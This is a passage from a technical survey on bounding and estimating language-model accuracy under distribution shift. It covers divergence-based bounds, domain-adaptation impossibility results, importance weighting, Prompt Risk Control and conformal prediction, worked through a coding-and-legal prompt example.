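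The chi-square bound can be looser than the total variation bound when a prompt type that was rare in P becomes more common. If legal prompts go from 1% to 5%, total variation bounds the gap at 0.04, but the chi-square bound from right-or-wrong grades is 0.12, because χ² divides by the small probability of legal prompts in P. The actual gap would be 0.012.

Like the KL divergence of Q from P, χ² is infinite when Q includes prompts that have zero probability under P. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) has the same restriction in its theorem on how similarly different models respond to a set of prompts. The theorem gives no guarantee when some of the evaluation prompts could not have appeared in the training data.

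The Wasserstein version does not need overlap, but the loss must change smoothly with the prompt, so that moving a prompt a distance d changes its loss by at most K · d, for some constant K. The gap is then at most K · W, where W is the Wasserstein distance. With coding prompts at 0 and legal prompts at 1, W is 0.4 and K is 0.3, so the bound is again 0.12.

This version can also account for prompts that never occurred in P. In the earlier variant where Q is 40% coding, 50% legal and 10% medical, accuracy could be as low as 0.66. If the medical prompts lie just beyond the legal ones, at 1.2, then W is 0.42, the limit is 0.126, and accuracy is at least 0.714.

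*Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (2025) proves a bound of this kind for a model that predicts a number. The bound is the training error plus a term that depends on the Wasserstein distance and on how fast the true function and the model's predictions can change. According to the paper, these rates only need to hold on the training and test inputs, which makes them easier to derive. Checking the true function's rate on those inputs would still require knowing its values at the test points.

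Smoothness is a strong assumption for language. "Can my landlord evict me without notice?" and "Can my landlord evict me with notice?" are nearly the same text, but a model may get one right and the other wrong. If two prompts 0.01 apart have losses of 0 and 1, K is at least 100, so a Wasserstein distance of 0.4 gives a limit of at least 40. A sample can only show that K is at least some value, because the loss might change more sharply between prompts outside the sample.

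| Limit based on | What the developer knows about the loss | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of Q from P | lies between 0 and 1 | 0.44 |
| KL divergence of P from Q | lies between 0 and 1 | 0.41 |
| Total variation | lies between 0 and 1 | 0.40 |
| Chi-square | right-or-wrong grades average 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Total variation | lies between 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Chi-square | accuracy on each type | 0.12 |
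| Wasserstein | changes by at most 0.3 per unit of distance | 0.12 |

Changing the distance moves the bound only between 0.37 and 0.44, while knowing more about the losses lowers it to 0.12. But a developer who knows the accuracy on each type of prompt can calculate the gap directly and doesn't need a bound. Developers want a bound when they are uncertain about the losses on the new prompts, which is when these bounds are loosest.

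Even the limit of 0.40 is hard to obtain for real prompts. Two samples of real prompts have almost no exact texts in common, so their total variation distance is close to 1 even if nothing has shifted. Sorting prompts by topic gives a usable number, but it can only make the distance smaller, and a valid bound needs a distance that is known to be large enough. A topic-level distance of 0.05 does not limit the gap to 0.05 unless the average loss within each topic stays the same. Embeddings have a similar problem because they may place prompts with different losses at the same point.

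### Counting only the differences that models can respond to

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, object that total variation cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and that it covers every possible set of inputs, though a given kind of model can only make mistakes on some of those sets. For yes-or-no classifiers from a fixed class H, such as all networks of one architecture, they replace total variation with the HΔH-divergence. This is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on P and how often they disagree on Q.

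The app update that put curly quotation marks into every target prompt makes total variation 1, because no target prompt now matches a source prompt exactly. If the classifiers in H respond only to the topic, the update doesn't affect their disagreements, and half the HΔH-divergence stays at 0.40 in the coding and legal example.

The bound for any classifier h in H is

error on Q ≤ error on P + ½ · HΔH-divergence + λ

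To define λ, take the classifier h* in H with the smallest sum of its error on P and its error on Q. That sum is λ. The proof has three steps:

1. The error of h on Q is at most the error of h* on Q plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on Q.
2. That rate of disagreement is at most the rate on P plus half the HΔH-divergence.
3. The rate on P is at most the error of h on P plus the error of h* on P.

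Adding these up gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the two errors of h*. The bound needs λ because the HΔH-divergence only covers disagreements between two classifiers in H, and the correct answers may not match any classifier in H. The proof therefore uses h* in place of the correct answers, and λ accounts for the error this introduces.

Suppose all the prompts in the example are yes-or-no questions, and h* gets 5% of coding and 10% of legal questions wrong. Its error rate is 0.06 on P and 0.08 on Q, so λ is 0.14 and the bound is 0.16 + 0.40 + 0.14 = 0.70. The classifier in use has an actual error rate of 0.28 on Q. If no classifier in H is better than that one, λ is 0.16 + 0.28 = 0.44 and the bound is 1.00, which is uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 1.

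Estimating λ requires labels from the target, because λ includes the error of h* on Q. A developer who had those labels could measure the model's own error on Q and would have little use for the bound. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small, meaning some classifier in H does well in both settings. This is plausible for language models, since one large model can be good at both coding and law. But a class rich enough to make λ small also contains pairs of models that disagree only on prompts with curly quotation marks, so the divergence returns to its maximum of 2 and the bound again rules nothing out.

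A classifier like the one behind the proxy A-distance can estimate the divergence from unlabelled prompts. For most classes, finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable. A worse classifier has a higher error, so it underestimates the divergence, and the resulting limit may be false. The full theorem also adds a term for sampling error, which grows with the VC dimension of H, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that H can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of only 10, 1,000 prompts on each side and 95% confidence, that term is about 1.6. Reducing it to 0.1 would take around 450,000 prompts per side, and language models have far larger VC dimensions.

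A similar argument bounds the oracle gap, which is the difference in error on Q between a model trained on P and the best model for Q. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) shows that when the right answers do not change, this gap is at most twice the total variation distance between P and Q, plus a term for learning from a finite sample. The factor of two arises because the argument switches between P and Q twice, once for each model. In the original example, the bound is 0.80, while the oracle gap is zero.

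### Why some assumption is unavoidable

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that λ reflects more than a weakness in one proof. Suppose 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line alternate between source and target. The right answer is "no" at every source point and "yes" at every target point. The classifiers in H output "yes" below some cut-off and "no" above it.

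The shares of source and target points in any interval differ by at most 0.001, so the HΔH-divergence is 0.002 and these classifiers can barely distinguish the two sets. The shift also counts as a covariate shift, because no point occurs in both sets and so no point's answer changes. Each set has a perfect classifier, but a classifier that is perfect on the source gets nearly every target point wrong, and λ is 0.999.

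The covariate shift assumption is just as weak for prompts, because hardly any prompts appear verbatim in samples from both settings. It is useful only if we also assume that similar prompts have similar losses, or that accuracy within a topic is stable.

Their two theorems generalise the example by showing that covariate shift does not guarantee successful learning when combined with only a small λ or only a small divergence. In either case, for any learning method and any amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data, some assignment of correct answers gives the method at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more. The proofs construct two assignments that fit all the available data but give opposite answers on the target. Any output's error rates under the two assignments add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or higher. A small divergence and a small λ together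 are enough, and assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing.

These theorems concern learning, but the same construction rules out reliably predicting a fixed model's accuracy. Reversing the true label of every target example turns an accuracy of 0.9 into 0.1 without changing anything the developer can see, so any single prediction is off by at least 0.4 in one of the two cases. Reweighting the labelled examples to resemble the target does not solve the problem either. Ben-David and colleagues give two tasks with the same labelled and unlabelled data, where reweighting turns near-total failure into success on one and does the opposite on the other.

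These are worst cases, and users rarely send prompts whose right answers are the reverse of what similar prompts would suggest. The theorems show that when a prediction succeeds, it is because of some relation between old and new answers that can't be confirmed from the unlabelled prompts. They don't show that predictions usually fail.

### Effective mutual information

*Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed recent bound for generative models. The bound applies to models that take an image and a text question as input and answer in text. Open-ended answers are hard to mark right or wrong, so the paper replaces the loss with a measure based on mutual information, which is how much you can learn about the query from the answer.

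Effective mutual information (EMI) is the mutual information between queries and the model's answers, minus the mutual information between queries and reference answers. The subtraction accounts for some subjects allowing more varied answers than others. Suppose four equally common questions each have a different correct answer. The correct answers then carry 2 bits of information about the question. If a model answers two of the questions correctly and gives the same stock reply to the other two, its answers carry 1.5 bits, so its EMI is −0.5.

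EMI measures whether answers depend on the query, not whether they are correct. If a model gave each question the answer to a different question, its answers would still carry 2 bits of information and its EMI would be zero, the same as a perfect model's. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that relevance is the only aspect of answer quality EMI captures.

They connect EMI to win rate, the share of queries on which a judge prefers the model's answer to the reference. The proof replaces win rate with a smooth substitute, the average difference in reward between the two answers, where the reward is an answer's log-probability under the reference distribution. If the model's answers diverge from the reference distribution by at most δ on average, EMI and the substitute differ by at most δ + 4.4δ^(1/8). This condition excludes the model with swapped answers. But even for δ = 0.01, the bound is about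 2.5, and getting it below 0.1 requires δ smaller than 10^−13, so the support for using EMI in practice has to come from experiments.

Their Theorem 4.5 limits the drop in EMI from P to Q when the relations between image, text and answer stay the same:

drop in EMI ≤ Ĥ · (√JS of images + √JS of texts) + 8Δ^(1/4)

The two JS terms are Jensen-Shannon divergences between source and target. Ĥ is the largest value, over all queries, of the entropy of the reference answers plus the entropy of the model's answers. Δ adds up, over the two settings, how far the model's overall distribution of answers is from the reference distribution. Theorem 4.6 drops the assumption that the relations stay the same, and adds terms for changes in which texts go with which images, which images go with which texts, and which reference answers go with a given query. The last of these covers concept shift.

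The image and text terms require only the queries. The reference half of Ĥ, the concept-shift term and Δ all require reference answers, as does EMI itself. A developer who has only a log of new queries can therefore compute at most part of the bound.

Oh and colleagues present a text-only shift as a special case of Theorem 4.5, but the theorem's assumptions exclude it. If the images and the texts that go with each image stay the same, the texts as a whole cannot change. Translating the questions about a fixed set of images changes which texts go with each image, so it falls under Theorem 4.6. Theorem 4.5 does allow a change in the proportions of separate kinds of query, such as more charts with questions about charts.

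The second fault affects both theorems. Their proofs bound the difference in entropy between two distributions using an inequality that omits the number of possible answers. Suppose a model is perfect on P, but Q consists of about a million (2^20) equally common queries, each with its own correct answer, and the model gives the same reply to all of them. EMI falls by 20 bits, while the printed bounds allow at most 8. A standard correction multiplies the total variation distance by the logarithm of the number of possible answers. For answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that logarithm is about 1,560 bits, so a repaired theorem could be extremely loose.

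The experiments do not depend on the proofs. They tested four open models for images and text, LLaVA 1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT in sizes of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The baseline was a set of photographs with questions that resembles the models' instruction-tuning data. The 34 synthetic shifts combined blurred or frosted images with typing errors or replaced words. The 27 natural shifts combined more varied images, sorted into three levels of difficulty, with translations of the questions into six languages. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and judged the models' answers against them.

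| Correlation | 34 synthetic shifts | 27 natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| EMI with win rate (rank correlation, by model) | 0.652 to 0.794 | 0.457 to 0.720 |
| Drop in EMI with its bound (Pearson, by model) | 0.742 to 0.807 | 0.550 to 0.638 |
| Drop in EMI with its bound (Pearson, all models) | 0.746 | 0.565 |

When all models are pooled, the bound accounts for about 56% of the variance in the drop on synthetic shifts and 32% on natural ones. When Oh and colleagues estimated mutual information and divergence in other ways, the correlation between drop and bound stayed positive but ranged from 0.27 to 0.66. When they left out Δ, so that only the image and text divergences varied, the correlation was weaker but still moderate.

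These results suggest that the distances carry some information about performance, at least for large, deliberate changes like blurring an image or translating a question into Greek. But a correlation can't show that the bound is tight, or even valid. If three real drops were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, bounds of 10, 20 and 30 would correlate perfectly with them but be too loose to be useful. Bounds of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 would also correlate perfectly, but they would be invalid because the drops exceed them. Testing tightness requires comparing each bound with the actual drop, in the same units.

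*Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (2025) derives another bound on the drop in EMI, this one based on the model's internal representations, but it too is for models that take images. The closest text-only version is in *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory* (2025), which adapts the measure and the bound to models that play a character. That paper also restates Oh and colleagues' bound for distributions that have the same answers to the same inputs. Its appendix "Empirical Tightness of the Upper Bound" reports Pearson correlations for each type of shift, but these again don't establish whether the bound is tight.

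### Chains of thought and examples in the prompt

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies total variation to models that write out intermediate steps before answering. For losses between 0 and B, its theorem bounds the expected loss on Q by the average loss on n examples from P, plus 2B · TV, plus B√(log(1/δ)/2n), with probability 1 − δ. The factor of two is unnecessary, because the derivation at the start needs only B · TV. With 1,000 graded prompts and 95% confidence, the theorem's bound for the coding and legal example is 0.16 + 0.80 + 0.04, or about 1. Without the factor of two, the bound is 0.60, and the actual loss is 0.28.

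The sampling term is correct only if the model was fixed before anyone drew the examples. A model that memorised its training examples could have zero loss on them but a high loss on new prompts from the same source. Developers using the formula should therefore measure the average loss on held-out prompts.

To test their account, Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch on letter-string puzzles. One operation shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Models that scored 100% on familiar combinations of operations scored about 0.01% on a new combination of familiar operations, and zero when an operation was new. BLEU, which gives partial credit, fell more gradually, to 0.69 for new combinations, 0.45 when some operations were new and 0.29 when all were.

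These results fit the general idea that performance falls as test prompts move away from the training prompts, but total variation distance cannot explain them. None of the test prompts match a training prompt, so the distance is at its maximum of 1 in every test, and accuracy at that distance can be almost anything. When the researchers trained models on the two operations in one order and tested them on the opposite order, every final answer was right, because the order doesn't affect the result, but every chain of steps was wrong. In another test, all of the steps were right but only 0.01% of the answers were. The researchers also found that adding about 0.015% of the unseen data to training was enough for a model to adapt quickly, though this barely changes the total variation distance.

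*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) observes that models that reason in steps can sometimes succeed on inputs that have nothing in common with the training inputs. It therefore defines the risk directly on any test distribution, as the average loss after a fixed number of reasoning steps. A model that has learned a single step correctly may be able to repeat it on inputs for which a bound based on total variation gives no useful guarantee.

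For in-context learning, where a prompt contains a few solved examples and a new question, several recent results use Wasserstein distances. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) treats each task as a distribution over question-answer pairs, and training and use as two collections of tasks. It measures the Wasserstein distance between the two collections, where the distance between any two tasks is itself the Wasserstein distance between their distributions. The extra loss in use grows at most in proportion to the distance between the collections. Because the distributions include answers, a task with familiar questions but reversed answers counts as far from the training tasks.

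The paper also proves that transformers, the networks behind most language models, satisfy the smoothness condition when their inputs and parameters stay within finite limits. This guarantees that a constant K exists, but K may be enormous. If each layer could at most double a difference between two inputs, 32 layers could multiply it by about four billion. The bound also includes a term that remains even without any shift. It is proportional to k^(−1/d), where k is the number of solved examples in the prompt and d is the number of coordinates that describe a question and its answer. With d = 10, halving this term requires 1,024 times as many examples.

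*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) lets only the questions shift and keeps the tasks and the noise in the answers fixed. It uses a Wasserstein distance to bound how far a model falls short of an ideal Bayesian predictor. This shortfall is closer to the oracle gap than to the performance gap. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) calculates the error under shift directly instead of bounding it, which is possible because it studies a simplified attention model with known means, covariances and noise. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trains transformers on tasks from one part of a task space, tests them on tasks from outside that part, and stresses that success depends on the kind of shift.

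Some recent bounds for language models contain a KL divergence that does not measure the change from old prompts to new ones. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) bounds the true loss over a distribution of contexts using that distribution's KL divergence from a reference. But the measured loss is an average over the same contexts, and the KL term shrinks as the number of samples grows, so the bound covers sampling error. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), the KL divergence compares two distributions over the instructions a developer might write for a model, one from before tuning and one from after. Its bounds are tight enough to be informative about new examples from the same source, but they do not cover a change in what users ask.

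## Reweighting labelled prompts to estimate and certify performance

A developer who has graded a model's answers to prompts from P can reuse the grades for Q by counting some of them more heavily than others. The importance weight of a prompt is Q(x)/P(x), its probability under the target divided by its probability under the source. In the coding and legal example, coding prompts have a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and legal prompts have a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The weighted accuracy is

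0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.6 = 0.72

which is exactly the model's accuracy on Q. Total variation distance could only place that accuracy between 0.44 and 1.

Weighting works for any loss because the source probabilities cancel:

Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · L(x) = Σ Q(x) · L(x)

Reweighting requires covariate shift, meaning that the mix of prompts changes but the correct answer to each prompt does not. It also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of prompt in Q also appears in P. If the law on eviction notices has changed, the weighted average is still based on the old correct answers. If Q includes medical prompts and P has none, reweighting the coding and legal grades cannot show how well the model answers medical prompts.

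### How weighting shrinks the sample

A weighted average depends mostly on the prompts with large weights. Among 1,000 graded prompts from P, the 200 legal ones carry 600 of the total weight of 1,000. The effective sample size estimates how many prompts drawn directly from Q would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

In the example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9) = 500, half the real sample size, because the mean squared weight is 2. The mean squared weight also equals 1 + χ², so a larger χ² both loosens the chi-square bound and reduces the effective sample size.

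The formula is a rule of thumb because it ignores the losses. The weighted average of 1,000 grades has a standard error of 0.022, the same as an average of about 420 grades from Q. This is fewer than 500 because the legal grades, which carry the most weight, also vary the most.

Reweighting loses much more precision when prompts that are common in the target are rare in the source. If only 1% of P were legal, each legal prompt would have a weight of 60, ten legal prompts would carry 60% of the total weight, and the effective sample size would be 28.

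Real prompts differ in many features at once, and when the features are independent, their mean squared weights multiply. Suppose P and Q differ in ten such features, each as strongly as they differ in topic here. The mean squared weight is then 2^10 = 1,024, so 1,000 graded prompts are worth about one prompt from Q. About three-quarters of that mean comes from prompts with at least nine of the ten features that are more common in Q, but only about four in a million prompts from P have that many. A sample of 1,000 will almost never contain one, so the effective sample size computed from it will be far too high.

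### Estimating the weights

Nobody knows P(x) or Q(x) for real text, but a classifier can estimate their ratio without estimating either. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, describe the usual method. A developer trains a classifier to tell source from target prompts, as for the proxy A-distance, takes its probability p that a prompt came from the target, and computes

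weight = p / (1 − p) × (number of source prompts / number of target prompts)

With equal numbers of prompts from each side, a coding prompt in the example has a one-in-three chance of coming from the target, and a legal prompt has a three-in-four chance. The corresponding odds are 0.5 and 3, which are the correct weights.

Weighting requires an accurate probability p for each prompt, whereas the proxy A-distance requires only the classifier's error rate. When p is close to 1, small errors in it change the weight a lot. A probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, while 0.995 gives 199.

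Training a more accurate classifier does not necessarily help. If an app update puts curly quotation marks into every target prompt, a perfect classifier will give every source prompt a weight of zero. Those weights would be correct, since no prompt in that exact form occurs in P, but they would leave nothing to average when predicting how well the model answers.

Developers therefore compute weights from a reduced description of each prompt, such as its topic or its embedding. Lin, Li and colleagues consider it infeasible to estimate the ratio from raw prompts. They warn that even embeddings, which typically have 384 to 1,024 coordinates, can give very uneven weights when the shift is large. A cruder description gives better overlap and steadier weights but discards more information that might affect the loss.

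### Prompt Risk Control

An estimate of 0.72 could be wrong by chance, so a developer may want a limit that holds with a stated probability. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, provide such limits for choosing a system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer puts before every user's prompt. Their basic method, for use without a shift, has four steps:

1. Write several candidate system prompts, run the model with each on a set of user prompts, and give every answer a loss between 0 and 1.
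2. Choose a risk measure, which turns all the losses into one number, and a maximum acceptable risk, α.
3. For each candidate, compute an upper bound on its risk that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of user prompts.
4. Keep the candidates whose bound is below α. The developer can then pick among them on other grounds, such as helpfulness.

Testing many candidates gives many chances for a bound to fail, so each bound has to be stricter. With 500 graded answers and one candidate, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 0.055 to the observed average loss for 95% confidence. With 20 candidates, dividing the 5% chance of error among them raises this margin to 0.077. The method can also reject every candidate, and the developer then has to improve the model or accept more risk.

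The risk measure can be the average loss, but averages can hide rare bad answers. Suppose one system prompt gives every answer a toxicity of 0.02, while a second gives 98% of answers a toxicity of 0 and the rest a toxicity of 1. Both average 0.02. The average over the worst 5% of answers, known as conditional value at risk, is 0.02 for the first prompt and 0.40 for the second. The 95th percentile, known as value at risk, is 0.02 for the first and 0 for the second, which makes the more dangerous prompt look safer.

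Zollo and colleagues bound measures like these by first bounding the entire distribution of losses. With 1,000 graded answers and 95% confidence, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov method allows the true share of answers below any given loss to be up to 3.9 percentage points lower than the observed share, so the upper bound on the median is the loss at the 53.9th percentile of the sample. The method is much less useful for the worst answers because it allows 3.9% of answers to have the maximum loss. Even if every observed loss is zero, the upper bound on the average of the worst 5% is at least 0.77. The Berk–Jones method gives tighter bounds for extreme losses.

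Zollo and colleagues used Berk–Jones to test a chatbot, Flan-T5-XXL. They compared 20 system prompts on 3,500 user prompts, using one model to score toxicity and another to score helpfulness. They required, with 95% confidence, that at least 92.5% of answers score at most 0.05 for toxicity. On held-out prompts, the system prompt with the highest average helpfulness broke this limit, while the most helpful system prompt that had met the requirement stayed within it. In a test on summaries of medical questions, limiting how unevenly the losses were spread also led them to choose a different system prompt from the one with the best average.

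### Extending the limit to shifted prompts

These bounds require graded prompts from the distribution the model will face. For a covariate shift, Zollo and colleagues use graded source prompts and ungraded target prompts:

1. Train a classifier on the two sets, and compute a range for each prompt's weight. The ranges must all contain the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ_w. Use the middle of each range as the estimated weight.
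2. Keep each graded prompt with probability w/b, where b is at least as large as the largest estimated weight, and discard the others.
3. Bound the distribution of losses for the prompts that remain, as if there had been no shift.
4. Loosen that bound to allow for errors in the weights.
5. Compute the limit on the chosen risk measure, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ_w.

In the coding and legal example, b is 3, so the developer keeps every legal prompt and one coding prompt in six. Of 1,000 graded prompts, about 133 coding and 200 legal prompts remain, which matches the proportions of Q. If the developer knew the weights exactly, Hoeffding's inequality would add 0.067 to the average loss of 0.28 and give a limit of about 0.35. With the same 1,000 prompts, adding the total variation distance to the source loss gave a limit of 0.60.

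Discarding prompts leaves 333, whereas weighting them gives an effective sample size of 500. The number that remain depends on the largest weight, b, however rare it is. If only 1% of P were legal, b would be 60 and about 17 prompts would remain.

The ranges in the first step also depend on the assumption that the probability densities of source and target prompts vary smoothly. A sample can't confirm this assumption, but without something like it, we couldn't use the classifier's results on a sample to infer anything certain about the weights of other prompts.

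Zollo and colleagues tested the extended method on 40,000 scored prompts from ordinary chatbot use and 38,961 unscored prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. They trained the classifier on about a tenth of the data. For one system prompt, they bounded the median toxicity of the answers to the hostile prompts.

| Quantity | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Limit from ordinary prompts, ignoring the shift | 0.00078 |
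| Limit allowing for the shift | 0.01541 |
| Observed on held-out hostile prompts | 0.00083 |

The observed value exceeded the limit that ignored the shift by 0.00005. The limit that allowed for the shift held, and was nearly 19 times the observed value. Its guaranteed confidence is 90%, with δ and δ_w both set to 0.05. Both limits and the observed value are tiny on a scale from 0 to 1, so the test shows that the method can produce a usable limit under a real shift but gives little evidence of how much protection it offers. The median is also an odd choice for hostile prompts, because almost half of the answers could be extremely toxic without changing it.

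The guarantee covers only the population from which the hostile prompts came. Zollo and colleagues state that the ungraded prompts must be a fair sample of what the model will receive, but attackers have no reason to send prompts that resemble that sample. The guarantee also limits only the loss as measured, so if a toxicity scorer misses politely worded harm, the limit will be valid for the scores but won't account for that harm.

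### Conformal prediction under shift

For each prompt, conformal prediction returns a set of candidate answers as large as needed to contain the correct one with a chosen probability, say 90%. For multiple-choice questions, a developer scores each question with a known answer by one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. With 99 such questions, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new question, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new question comes from the same distribution, its correct answer's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 scores, so the set contains the correct answer with probability 90%.

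Under a shift, each graded score counts in proportion to its weight instead of equally, and the new prompt's weight is assigned to an infinite score. Tibshirani and colleagues proved the basic theorem in 2019, and *KMM-CP* (2026) restates it. The sets contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time on Q if the shift is a covariate shift, overlap holds, and the weights are exact.

The infinite score protects against prompts that are poorly represented in the graded sample. In the example, the graded prompts have a total weight of 1,000, so a new legal prompt with a weight of 3 barely moves the threshold. A new prompt with a weight of 200 would put a sixth of the total weight on the infinite score. That exceeds the permitted 10%, so the set would have to contain every possible answer, which ensures that it includes the right one but gives the user no information.

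In practice the weights are never exact. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) describes estimated weights as an open problem for earlier guarantees, and derives upper and lower bounds on the actual risk that depend on the error in the weights and on any change in the correct answers. In its tests on synthetic and real shifts, the failure rate stayed close to the target rate when methods that ignored the shift missed it. But a developer who lacks correct answers for the target prompts can't measure how much those answers have changed, so part of the bound remains an assumption. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) avoids estimating the weights directly, which could be useful for text, but its reported successes are on crime statistics and microscope images.

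The theorem's 90% is also an average over all the graded samples a developer might have drawn. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) notes that, even without a shift, about half of large samples give sets that fall short of the target. With 1,000 graded prompts, the typical shortfall is about one percentage point. Under a shift, the paper bounds the shortfall for a given sample using the chi-squared divergence and the average weight of the most heavily weighted 10% of target prompts (for a 90% target), so it doesn't need the largest weight. If one target prompt in 1,000 has a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of about 1, that average is about 11, whereas the rejection step in Prompt Risk Control would discard nearly all the graded prompts.

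### Conformal sets for language models

Lin, Li and colleagues adapt the method to language models. They embed each question and train a classifier on the embeddings to estimate the weights. To keep an unusual prompt's set from including every answer, they replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight among the graded prompts. All target prompts then share one threshold.

This keeps some of the original theorem's conservatism. The infinite score receives at least 1/(n_eff + 1) of the total weight, so for a 90% target the sets must contain every answer once the effective sample size n_eff falls below 9. In the variant with 1% legal prompts, where n_eff is 28, the infinite score receives 5.7% of the weight, and the threshold is much stricter than without the shift.

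The change also weakens the guarantee. The theorem now guarantees only 90% minus a sum that depends on how much the distribution of the model's scores differs between graded and new prompts. The sum is small if prompts with similar embeddings have similar score distributions, but checking this requires target answers.

They tested the method on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, by calibrating on one of 17 subjects and testing on another, which gave 272 ordered pairs of subjects. They ran 16 open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on each pair. With the standard method, every model had some pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell short. The weighted method raised the median coverage for every model, but its sets were moderately larger.

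Larger sets raise coverage whether or not the weights are right. Lin, Li and colleagues answer that coverage improved most on the pairs where the standard method had failed, and hardly changed where it had succeeded. However, loosening the threshold equally for every pair would tend to produce the same pattern, because pairs with high coverage have little room to improve. Comparing the results with the standard method at a stricter target, chosen to give sets of the same average size, would separate the effect of the weights from the effect of larger sets.

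These tests also benefited from having six fixed answer choices. For open-ended answers, a developer would first have to define what counts as a set of answers and when it contains a correct one. Lin, Li and colleagues leave open-ended answers to later work, and they warn against taking larger sets as a sign that the model has become more reliable.

### What the weights leave out

Every method so far corrects only for differences that appear in its description of the prompts. Suppose the developer records only topics, but the legal prompts in P are three-quarters definitions and one-quarter contract reviews, while in Q these proportions are reversed. The model gets 70% of definitions and 30% of reviews right. Legal accuracy on P is still 0.6, so reweighting by topic still gives an estimate of 0.72 for Q. But legal accuracy on Q is 0.4, which brings overall accuracy down to 0.60. The estimate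 is 0.12 too high, and grading more prompts from P will not reduce the error unless the developer separates the two kinds of legal prompt.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish two ways to miss such a difference. It may be missing from the text, like the writer's identity, or it may be in the text but get lost when an encoder turns the text into numbers. For example, a count of topics doesn't capture the difference between definitions and contract reviews, though a human reader could see it at once.

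They start from the doubly robust estimate, which combines weights with a model that predicts the loss on each prompt:

estimate = average predicted loss on Q + weighted average over P of (actual loss − predicted loss)

The second term corrects the predictions using the graded answers. If either the weights or the predictions are right, the estimate is right on average. In the coding and legal example, suppose the predicted loss is wrongly 0.2 for every prompt. With the correct weights, the correction adds 0.08, giving the true loss of 0.28 on Q. If instead every weight is wrongly 1 but the predictions are correct, at 0.1 for coding and 0.4 for law, the average prediction on Q is 0.28 and the correction averages zero. With both the wrong predictions and the wrong weights, the estimate is 0.16, the old loss on P.

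This protects against a bad fit, but the weights and the predictions usually come from the same description of the prompts. When definitions and reviews both count as "legal", the weights and the predictions are right for each topic, but the estimate is still 0.28 when the true loss is 0.40.

### Bounding the omitted-variable bias

To limit this error, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael adapt a formula by Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, who developed it for causal estimates in economics and statistics. It compares an estimate based on the available variables with one that also includes the missing ones:

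true loss − estimated loss = ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The factors are easiest to understand with numbers from the example:

| Factor | Meaning | In the example | Can the developer measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ² | mean squared error when predicting the loss from the topic | 0.12 | yes |
| ν² | mean squared weight, using the topic only | 2 | yes |
| C_Y² | share of σ² that the missing variable would explain | 0.05 | no |
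| C_D² | proportional rise in the mean squared weight if the variable were included | 1.2 | no |
| ρ | correlation between the errors in predicted loss and in weight | 1 | no |

The square root of 0.05 × 1.2 × 0.12 × 2 is 0.12, exactly the error in the estimate. The distinction between definitions and reviews explains only 5% of the remaining variation in the grades, yet it lowers accuracy as much as the change in topics does.

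Omitting a variable causes bias only if the variable affects the loss, differs in frequency between P and Q, and these two differences are correlated. C_D would be zero if reviews were harder than definitions but equally common among legal prompts in P and Q, and C_Y would be zero if reviews were more common in Q but no harder. The correlation ρ lies between −1 and 1. Here it is 1 because only one distinction is missing and reviews are both harder than definitions and more common in Q. When many variables are missing, some may make the target harder and others easier, so the errors partly cancel.

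A developer who assumes upper limits on the three unknown factors can add their product to the estimated loss to get a worst case. Like the chi-square bound, this requires finite weights. If Q contains a hidden kind of prompt that never occurs in P, C_D is infinite and the worst case doesn't rule out any level of loss.

The preprint defines ρ as a squared correlation and then squares it again in the bound. With a true correlation of 0.5, this would allow for only half of the real bias, so the bound could be false. Chernozhukov and colleagues correctly use the plain correlation, as does the formula above. A cautious developer can set ρ to 1, which avoids the squaring problem. The preprint also adds the product to the loss computed with full information, but the worst case has to start from the loss estimated without that information.

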